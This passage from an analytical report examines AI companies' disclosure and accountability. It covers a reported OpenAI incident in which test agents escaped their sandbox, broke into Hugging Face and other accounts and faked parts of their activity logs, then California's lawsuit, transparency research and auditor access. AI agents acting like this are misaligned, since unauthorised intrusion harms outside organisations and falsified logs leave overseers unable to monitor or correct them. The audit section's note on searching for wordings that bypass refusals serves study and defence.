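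Most of the pressure for more detail then came from OpenAI's own industry. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions at a round table. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face published a 23-page account on 28 July, and OpenAI added that day that its models had also got into four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August.

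Outsiders also compared the incident with OpenAI's published safety framework, in which the company promises to halt development of any model that reaches a "critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought the models had reached that level, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had accused OpenAI in February, agreed on a plain reading of the framework, but saw room for argument about how severe the exploited flaws had to be to count. The framework allowed outsiders to ask OpenAI a precise question within days, but OpenAI did not answer it, and they had no power to require a reply.

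OpenAI did give the research groups METR and Redwood Research inside access. However, it let them examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, Mission Local reports. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report explains a good deal about what the agents did but very little about the company's own conduct, most of which OpenAI did not disclose.

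The dispute over how OpenAI learned of the incident shows why that matters. OpenAI said in its 21 July announcement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. In a later complaint, the California Department of Justice describes OpenAI as claiming that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. These accounts could both be true if staff noticed the activity but did not realise what it was. The outside investigators had agreed not to look into that kind of question.

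### Why the AI safety law did not apply

California's SB 53 played almost no part in this. Nobody had died or been injured, and a state official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Another part of the law covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. This seems closer to what happened, since METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of its own staff. The state would also have to show that the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

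Even if the law had required OpenAI to report to the state, the report would have been confidential, and OpenAI would have had 15 days to make it. The public probably learned who was responsible before that deadline.

### How California came to sue

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in early September. He already had some leverage over the company because he was one of the officials who approved its conversion into a more conventional for-profit company in 2025, and in return OpenAI signed a binding agreement with safety commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

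He sued on 16 November under two old and very general laws, neither of which mentions AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public by saying the tests were under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court had ruled on any of these allegations by early December.

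*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state, however, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

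The objection that OpenAI was singled out is partly fair, because Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents getting into other organisations' systems without permission. But other companies' problems are no defence to the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If the court counted every loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would come to $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations differently, and in 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, in a case with roughly 240,000 violations. The charge of misleading the public could therefore cost OpenAI far more than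 the attack itself, and an order restricting how it tests models could cost even more.

Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a court to halt further development of frontier models. Like the state, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs, but not the state, to show that they lost money or property. They may be able to argue that they had to spend their own resources responding to the danger, which California's Supreme Court accepted as sufficient in a different case in 2023. Even then, persuading a judge to stop five companies from developing new models looks much harder than getting an order for better test environments.

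Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies' own statements. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes chief executives on the chance that AI will end in disaster. It also cites a filing Anthropic made to prepare for selling shares, which warned that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Securities law requires companies to warn investors about serious risks, and the nonprofits are now using that warning as evidence in an unfair competition lawsuit.

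### What did the work?

Disclosure started the process, and the victim's disclosure mattered most. Hugging Face had its own record of the attack, had reported it to law enforcement and had announced it publicly. OpenAI might have come forward without any of that, but keeping quiet would have been a considerable risk because investigators were already looking for the attacker.

Hugging Face did little to punish OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and the two companies worked together on the investigation. Having an identifiable victim seems to have mattered mainly because it made the harm hard to deny and easy to explain. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which has led to no public enforcement action, the evidence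 was also public and quite precise, but no one could identify anyone the model had hurt. The two cases also differ in severity, so the presence of a victim can't fully explain their different outcomes.

Harm to a victim was also not enough to bring prompt public disclosure when there was no publicity. In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to Reuters reporting cited by Mission Local, but the public did not hear about it until September. Press attention can also partly explain the pace of disclosure in July, when OpenAI added new details within a week of the demands from executives and journalists.

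Most of the remaining effect came from powers Bonta already had. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records and got little. Bonta's office could issue a subpoena and go to court, and according to its complaint, it obtained an admission that the public list of incidents left out about two-thirds of them. If voluntary disclosure had been working well, the list would have been much closer to complete. OpenAI's earlier public statements were still of some use, because a company that has promised the public strict control can be sued for deceiving it, which is harder to do when the company has promised nothing.

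It is hard to tell how much any of this changed OpenAI's conduct. Within days, the company reported tighter controls on its systems that slowed its research, and by late August it was adding more isolated test environments and more monitoring. All of that came before the subpoena. But the agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research systems, so it had a strong reason to make these changes even if nobody outside had found out.

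Other companies may respond by disclosing more or by disclosing less. Anthropic and Meta published incidents of their own after July, as supporters of disclosure would hope. But the first company to face a state lawsuit is one that admitted a great deal, and a rival's lawyers may conclude that it is safer to keep fewer records and announce less. In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, and that nobody knew how many others had happened at companies that did not disclose them. Keeping quiet would become the riskier choice only if a regulator could find those failures itself.

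## Can disclosure strengthen the organisations it is meant to limit?

When disclosure fails, the organisation usually keeps about as much power as it had, but sometimes it may gain more. In 2006 American regulators made companies disclose more about executive pay, partly to stop executives from collecting pay they had not earned. Pay went up, according to an unpublished study cited by the law professor David Pozen in *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018).

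Critics of transparency have described at least eight ways in which disclosure might cause what they call entrenchment, an increase in the security or reach of an organisation's existing power. Controlled experiments provide evidence on only two of these, and they involved students rather than AI companies. Court cases, audits or surveys provide evidence on some of the others, and the rest are supported only by argument.

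### Does admitting a conflict of interest make it worse?

An AI company that tests its own model for dangers has a conflict of interest, because it makes money by releasing the model. The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict, so readers can discount what the company tells them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), suspected that disclosure could make advice worse. An adviser who expects people to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading people he has warned, which the paper calls moral licensing.

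They tested this on 147 students. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Others, the advisers, examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate, while the rest earned more when the estimators guessed too high. Some of the estimators whose advisers had this conflict of interest saw a note about it in large bold type under the suggestion.

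| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators seemed to trust the advice less, as the gap between the advisers' suggestions and their own guesses grew by about $2.50, but the suggestions had risen by $4. The estimators therefore made larger errors. They also earned about a fifth less than when the conflict was hidden, although that difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

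Jars of coins were not an ideal choice, because most people underestimated them and inflated advice was often closer to the truth by accident. The average jar held $18.16, and with disclosure the average guess was only two cents below that. Estimators still did worse on individual jars, partly because the suggestions and guesses varied more. In later work with house prices instead of coins, the same researchers found that people think it more acceptable for an adviser to give manipulative advice after disclosing the conflict.

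The advisers in these experiments could not get rid of their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein ran three experiments in which advisers could avoid a conflict, and disclosure deterred them from accepting one, so that they would have nothing to disclose.

Evidence from medicine, where American laws make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors, is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews several studies. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A later federal law had little effect on average payments, but drug companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Another study found that payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Perhaps disclosure led doctors who received little to stop taking the money, but made those who received the most feel that taking it was respectable.

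A frontier developer can reduce its conflict of interest by letting outsiders test its models, and disclosure may push it to do so, but it will always profit from a release. OpenAI's admission that it had no robust test for autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex was useful to outsiders, but it may also have made the release feel more acceptable to the people who approved it. Nobody has studied whether candour has this effect inside AI companies.

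### Disclosure instead of limits

The broadest of the eight arguments is that disclosure replaces rules about conduct. People worry about something a company does, and the company offers to publish information about it or a legislature requires it to. Because everyone can see that something has been done, the pressure for a ban or a break-up fades, and the company carries on with a better reputation.

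The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute introduced the term "transparency-washing" for this in *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (2021), which examines initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook. In a later chapter, *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, she draws on decades of psychological research showing that people judge whether a result is fair largely by the procedure that produced it. A company can therefore gain legitimacy by improving its procedures without changing its policies. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews individual decisions and so draws attention away from how the company makes its money.

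A company's choice of what to disclose can also direct attention to somebody else. *Platform Humanism and Internal Opacity* examines the transparency reports of online services, which list requests from governments and courts for users' data. The reports leave out how the companies themselves use that data.

Zalnieriute's cases are good illustrations, but they cannot show that the companies would have faced stronger rules if they had disclosed less. One of them suggests that the strategy can backfire. Google created an outside council in 2019 to advise on its AI principles and would not explain how it had chosen a controversial member. Its employees protested, and Google had to dissolve the council.

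Pozen provides better evidence that disclosure replaces limits. American reformers in the early twentieth century wanted publicity to support a stronger regulatory state. He argues that since the 1980s, disclosure has increasingly become a "stock substitute" for direct regulation. In 2017, for example, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission proposed dropping the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. Providers would only have to disclose their practices.

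The clearest case is campaign finance, where reformers had meant disclosure and spending limits to work together against corruption. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on political spending by corporations but left disclosure rules in place, and those rules arguably gave the judges a reason to remove the limits.

It is less clear that disclosure has replaced stricter limits on AI, and a disclosure law can also be a first step towards them. California passed its disclosure law, SB 53, only after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, so the limits had already failed. After the Hugging Face attack, a state senator proposed new ones.

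Companies also fight disclosure in court, as xAI has done in California, which would be odd if disclosure reliably protected them. Disclosure also sometimes works without a new limit on the activity being disclosed. Pozen cites the Toxics Release Inventory, which makes American factories report the pollutants they release. Researchers have credited it with reducing pollution. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced a score for AI companies' openness, accepts that companies can use transparency to deflect scrutiny, but argues that it also exposes malpractice and lets the public respond. Pozen would probably agree with much of this, since he wants to keep disclosure and combine it with regulation.

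### Who is responsible after a warning?

Disclosing a risk can shift responsibility for it from an organisation to the people it warns. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure often hurts the people it is meant to help. A company can give its customers information they cannot understand or use, then say it warned them if something goes wrong. As Pozen explains, they think this can make both customers and regulators complacent, and can weaken older legal protections against fraud and grossly unfair contracts.

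In 2000, for example, a task force from two US government departments found that most low-income home-loan borrowers could not understand the written disclosures they received, or could not shop for another loan. The disclosures did little for these borrowers but helped shield predatory lenders in cases of possible fraud. Similarly, Zalnieriute notes that under the traditional American approach, companies avoid liability as long as they post a privacy policy describing what they do with people's data.

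Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important answers. This advice is sensible for someone who knows the subject, but people often ask a chatbot about a medicine or a contract because they have no good way of checking the answer. If these users sue, the notice may still help the company.

Even people who understand a warning may not be able to correct for it. Cain describes an experiment with Moore in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50 per cent above or below the right answer. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The students' answers still moved towards the figure, and the warnings made no significant difference.

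Information can help when it fits a choice that people are able to make. Pozen mentions an experiment in which older Americans received a letter comparing what their own medicines would cost under different insurance plans. More of them switched plans, and their predicted costs fell by an average of about $100 a year. They did not have to work out what the information meant for them, and they had other plans to choose from.

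A company that publishes a warning tends to shift the risk to the user, but publishing a promise can leave the risk with the company, as in California's lawsuit over OpenAI's assurances about its tests.

### Hiding information in plain sight

Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) distinguish visibility from transparency in *Managing Opacity*. Information is visible if someone has recorded and stored it, the organisation has approved its release, and outsiders can find and interpret it. Stohl and colleagues propose that past some point, additional information makes it harder to work out how an organisation reached a decision, although people usually assume that more visibility means more transparency.

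Disclosure can strengthen an organisation by accident or on purpose, as when a firm buries important information in a mass of documents. A subtler tactic is to brief selected people first with a favourable interpretation. When the full information comes out, they are less likely to examine it because they think they already know what it contains. A company that briefs a few journalists before publishing a long safety report could benefit in this way, even if it didn't intend to.

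An organisation can also comply with a disclosure rule by changing what it records. When American laws require public bodies to meet in the open, members sometimes settle matters in unofficial meetings beforehand. The record of the public meeting then includes the votes but almost none of the reasons for them.

Poor organisation can make information as hard to find as excessive volume does. In the early 1970s the library of the London School of Economics had three catalogues, one of which listed books in order of arrival. Any reader could consult it, but only those with plenty of time would have found a particular book that way.

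Stohl and colleagues offer a theory without measuring anything, but studies of social media companies support parts of it. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) audits what technology companies publish about child sexual exploitation on their services. Half the companies passed. Discord, Meta and TikTok made disclosures so flawed that some or all of their data were useless, and five other companies disclosed nothing on the subject. Papaevangelou analysed reports platforms filed under a European code on disinformation, and found that their free-text format left room for repetitive and irrelevant material. Readers needed considerable effort to work out what the platforms had done.

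Neither study shows that the companies meant to confuse anyone. A company may publish bad data because its own records are bad, or because the staff who write the report do not understand them.

The volume of disclosed documents should also matter less now that outsiders can use AI to read them. A language model can search thousands of pages for contradictions in minutes. It can make mistakes, but a human can check the passages it finds. These tools do not help when nobody wrote a decision down or when figures do not mean what their labels suggest.

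### Why did OpenAI ask for a tougher law?

Rules with high fixed costs can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose a monitoring system costs $50 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one that takes in $500 million. The smaller company may grow more slowly, sell itself to a larger one, or give up on training frontier models.

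Critics saw a possible example in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed the year before. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and improve their security throughout development.

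Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who thinks the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Kimura is the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, so his company might gain from such rules. OpenAI made much the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025, telling Governor Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

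OpenAI had other selfish reasons to ask. It had already begun to improve its safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make its competitors do the same. The request also made the company look responsible a month after its models had attacked Hugging Face. Finally, the request defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, so a model that escaped its controls but stayed within OpenAI's own systems would apparently not count.

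The public-spirited reading of OpenAI's proposal is just as easy to support. The Hugging Face attack had exposed a real gap in SB 53, and the proposal addressed it. A company that bears the cost of safety alone has a reason to cut corners, so wanting the same rules for everyone can be both selfish and good for the public. Kimura himself accepts that the rules could protect OpenAI and still be necessary.

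The rules would also protect large companies from competition less than the argument suggests. Because SB 53 has a $500 million revenue threshold, the extra costs would fall mostly on OpenAI and its large competitors. A start-up would bear them only if legislators lowered the threshold or other states copied the rules without it. A company approaching $500 million might still hesitate to grow, but SB 53 is too new for anyone to know whether this has happened.

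### Can a warning work as an advertisement?

A company that warns the public about its model's dangerous abilities is also telling customers that the model is very capable. Investors may invest more money, and governments may treat the company as an indispensable adviser. If so, the company gains influence by disclosing a risk, even if the disclosure is honest.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Citing this leap in hacking ability, the company kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Matthews (2026), an artist and doctoral researcher, objects in *Disclosure and Dissolution* that by presenting Mythos as both dangerous and necessary, Anthropic practised "disclosure calibrated to competitive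 positioning rather than genuine accountability". Matthews thinks that fear sells products as well as hope does, and that Anthropic's policy of "responsible scaling" has become a way to stand out from competitors.

This short workshop paper offers no evidence about Anthropic's motives or about how customers and investors reacted. There is some evidence that the warning was accurate. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, although it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Holding back a model also costs the company money, because it cannot sell the model widely in the meantime.

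Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The dates are consistent with a supporter's view that the company waited until it had suitable safeguards, and also with a critic's view that it had enjoyed two months of publicity for its next product.

Looking at which risks companies disclose may be more informative. A warning that a model can break into almost any system is flattering, because customers may want those skills for defence, whereas an admission that staff ignored alarms or lost control of a model is unflattering. If companies disclosed risks mainly to advertise, they would publish plenty of flattering warnings and as few unflattering admissions as possible.

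California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its losses of control off its public list, which would fit that pattern. But a company has legal reasons to keep quiet about its failures whether or not it uses warnings as advertising, and many AI companies have published embarrassing results they could have left out.

### Who benefits first from interpretability?

Interpretability research may benefit a model's developer long before it helps anyone else understand the model. Most interpretability methods require access to the model's weights or activations. For a closed model, only the developer and the people it invites have that access, even when the method itself has been published.

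The same methods can help a developer change a model as well as understand it. If researchers find the internal signal for a behaviour, they can often strengthen or weaken it. A company could use this to make a chatbot more honest, but also to make it steer people towards the company's products, or to detect that a user is short of money before the user mentions it. The user would see only the answers, so a discovery that everyone can read about might widen the gap between what the company and outsiders can do.

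Anthropic needed access that outsiders lacked to discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised tests without saying so. This is a mild example of such an advantage, because the company used it to look for a safety problem and told people what it found.

Better control over a model also doesn't necessarily give an organisation more power over the public. OpenAI had too little control over the models that attacked Hugging Face, and other organisations suffered as a result. Outsiders can also use the methods when they have the weights, as Shone and Dunlap did. The worry about entrenchment is therefore mostly about who gets access and who decides what to do with it. This worry is plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether outsiders are catching up or falling behind.

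### What do open weights give away?

In *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that publishing a model's weights does much less to spread power than its supporters claim. Outsiders who download a model still depend on large companies for computing, and usually on the software tools those companies have built. They cannot create the next large model without vast amounts of data and computing. The company that published the weights can benefit from what outsiders build on them and use its reputation for openness to argue against regulation.

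Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports part of this. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software, so its less favourable findings are particularly credible. None of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. In its survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, at 27 per cent. Professional developers were also 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into working products than closed ones.

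The details of Mozilla's survey are less gloomy. Concerns about security, privacy or compliance were cited almost as often as computing costs, at 26 per cent. Larger firms were no more likely than small ones to get open models into use, which Mozilla takes as a sign that the obstacle is poor tools and not a shortage of money. The survey asked about using models, so it cannot show how much the need for computing power keeps people from training new ones, which is the more important question for Widder and colleagues.

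Open models have also become much stronger competitors since 2024. Mozilla estimates that they are only about four months behind closed ones. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Most people do not use AI through OpenRouter, but a company that charges too much or imposes unpopular terms now has more reason to fear losing customers.

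Open weights transfer some kinds of power to users and leave others with the developer. Someone who has downloaded a model can change it and decide what to use it for, and the developer cannot turn it off. But the developer chose the training data and decided what counted as a good answer, and it may not publish the next version. Seven of the eight open models on OpenRouter's list came from Chinese companies, so users who leave an American supplier may come to depend on a Chinese one for improvements.

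However, the computing power can be publicly owned. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the model's weights, data and training code.

### What would count against these arguments?

Several of these arguments fit almost any evidence. Critics can accuse a company of secrecy if it publishes little, and of hiding something in the volume if it publishes a lot. The arguments are more useful if their supporters say in advance what would disprove them.

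| Proposed effect | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a conflict leads to worse conduct | Experiments on students, mixed results for doctors | Companies' safety results stay as close to outside tests after they disclose a conflict as before |
| Disclosure replaces limits | Court decisions and historical cases | States with disclosure laws later pass binding limits at least as often as similar states without them |
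| Warnings shift responsibility to users | A government report, and an experiment on whether warnings help | Courts hold AI companies liable just as often when they have warned their users |
| Volume hides what matters | Theory, plus audits that found poor data | Reviewers find a serious problem as often in a long report as in a short one |
| Compliance costs protect large companies | Argument only | Companies near the revenue threshold keep growing as fast as before |
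| Risk warnings advertise capability | Argument only | Customers and investors respond no better to a warning than to other news about the company |
| Interpretability helps the developer first | Argument only | Outside auditors get the same access as the developer's staff, at the same time |
| Open weights leave power with the owners of computing and data | A survey and data on usage | Groups with little computing of their own use open weights to build competitive frontier models |

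Some of these tests would take years. For example, few companies that train frontier models have revenue near $500 million, so there would be little to compare. Testing whether long reports hide problems would be cheap. A researcher could insert the same false result into a long and a short version of a safety report, ask reviewers to look for problems, and let half of them use an AI system. If the reviewers with AI found the false result equally often in both versions, regulators could worry less about length and more about what companies leave out.

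## What has to be added before scrutiny limits power?

Even with excellent AI tools, a reviewer cannot find what a company never wrote down or left out of its disclosures. Someone has to look inside the company and have their findings acted on. Access for auditors is the mildest addition to disclosure, because auditors can learn a lot but cannot force anyone to act. Legislators can go further by protecting employees who speak up, letting people contest decisions, making companies pay for harm, and giving a public authority the power to delay or stop an AI system.

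### How much can an auditor see?

An audit can repair the first two links of the accountability chain by correcting a wrong or incomplete disclosure and putting the information in front of people who understand it. How well it does this depends on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can learn |
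|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and read the outputs | Whether the model fails the tests the auditor thought of |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | Examine the weights and activations, and retrain the model | Whether it has abilities or faults that ordinary use does not reveal |
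| Outside-the-box | Read the code, documentation, training data and internal test results | What the developer already knew, and where to look for problems |

Suppose an auditor asks a model to help with a cyberattack and it refuses. With black-box access, she can reword the request, but if the model keeps refusing, she can't tell whether it lacks the skill or has only learned to decline. With white-box access, she can retrain a copy on a few examples of compliance. If the copy then helps, the model already had the skill, and anyone who stole the weights could retrain it the same way. She can also calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, to find wordings that get past the refusal much faster than by guessing.

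Companies worry that auditors will leak a model's weights. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work at a secure site. The fear of leaks is therefore a poor reason to refuse deeper access, although a company that runs the interface might be able to watch what the auditors try.

An auditor may not learn from any of this who overruled a warning. To find out, she would have to read internal messages and talk to employees, which is the main reason for placing evaluators inside a company.

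### Access that companies grant

In October 2026 Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer to the public for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

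Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

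OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each also works within an agreed scope, which a company can use to avoid awkward questions. OpenAI's terms for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded its own safeguards.

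A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from an audit of people he had lived with or dated.

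Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This seems the most serious of the three points. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The charge that METR is too friendly looked weaker by November. A small METR team had spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team read internal data on released and unreleased models, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

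Anthropic had published its own report in August, which described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

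The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers would have guessed how close the two numbers were. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have found the discrepancy.

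Five days later Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have contributed, but a company about to sell shares has other reasons to be careful about what it tells investors. Slightly better evidence of influence comes from the spring, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and expected the company to update the public version with changes described in the review.

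The opening of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the weakness of the arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it announced in October for the embedded team.

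Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. Those reasons matter because the published numbers leave much open to dispute. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. However, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

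Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, because publishing detailed evidence about faster AI research could speed up that research and so add to the danger METR was assessing. But Anthropic would want to keep that evidence from competitors even if it were harmless, and the public cannot tell how much each motive influenced the redactions.

### Access that the law requires

California nearly required audits in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that an Assembly committee added mandatory third-party audits to SB 53 and approved the bill by nine votes to none. The version Governor Newsom later signed did not include the requirement.

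In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. The state will certify organisations that can review models and recommend changes. That month, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also asked officials to consider whether large developers should have to let such organisations work on site, and whether their safety frameworks and risk reports should be independently verified. The order gives the state until May 2027 to publish the certification criteria, so no organisations have been certified yet.

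Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that added the audits in 2025, introduced a stronger bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026. According to her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, which would cover the months when SB 53 requires no public report. The bill has not yet had a hearing.

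There is good evidence that it matters who picks the auditor, though it comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. They later paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under this scheme were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

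The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much random assignment contributed by itself. The rechecking may have mattered just as much, and remeasuring the smoke from a chimney is easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developer. Still, most auditors chosen by the plants told them what they wanted to hear, and a developer that picks its own evaluators can also stop inviting the strict ones.

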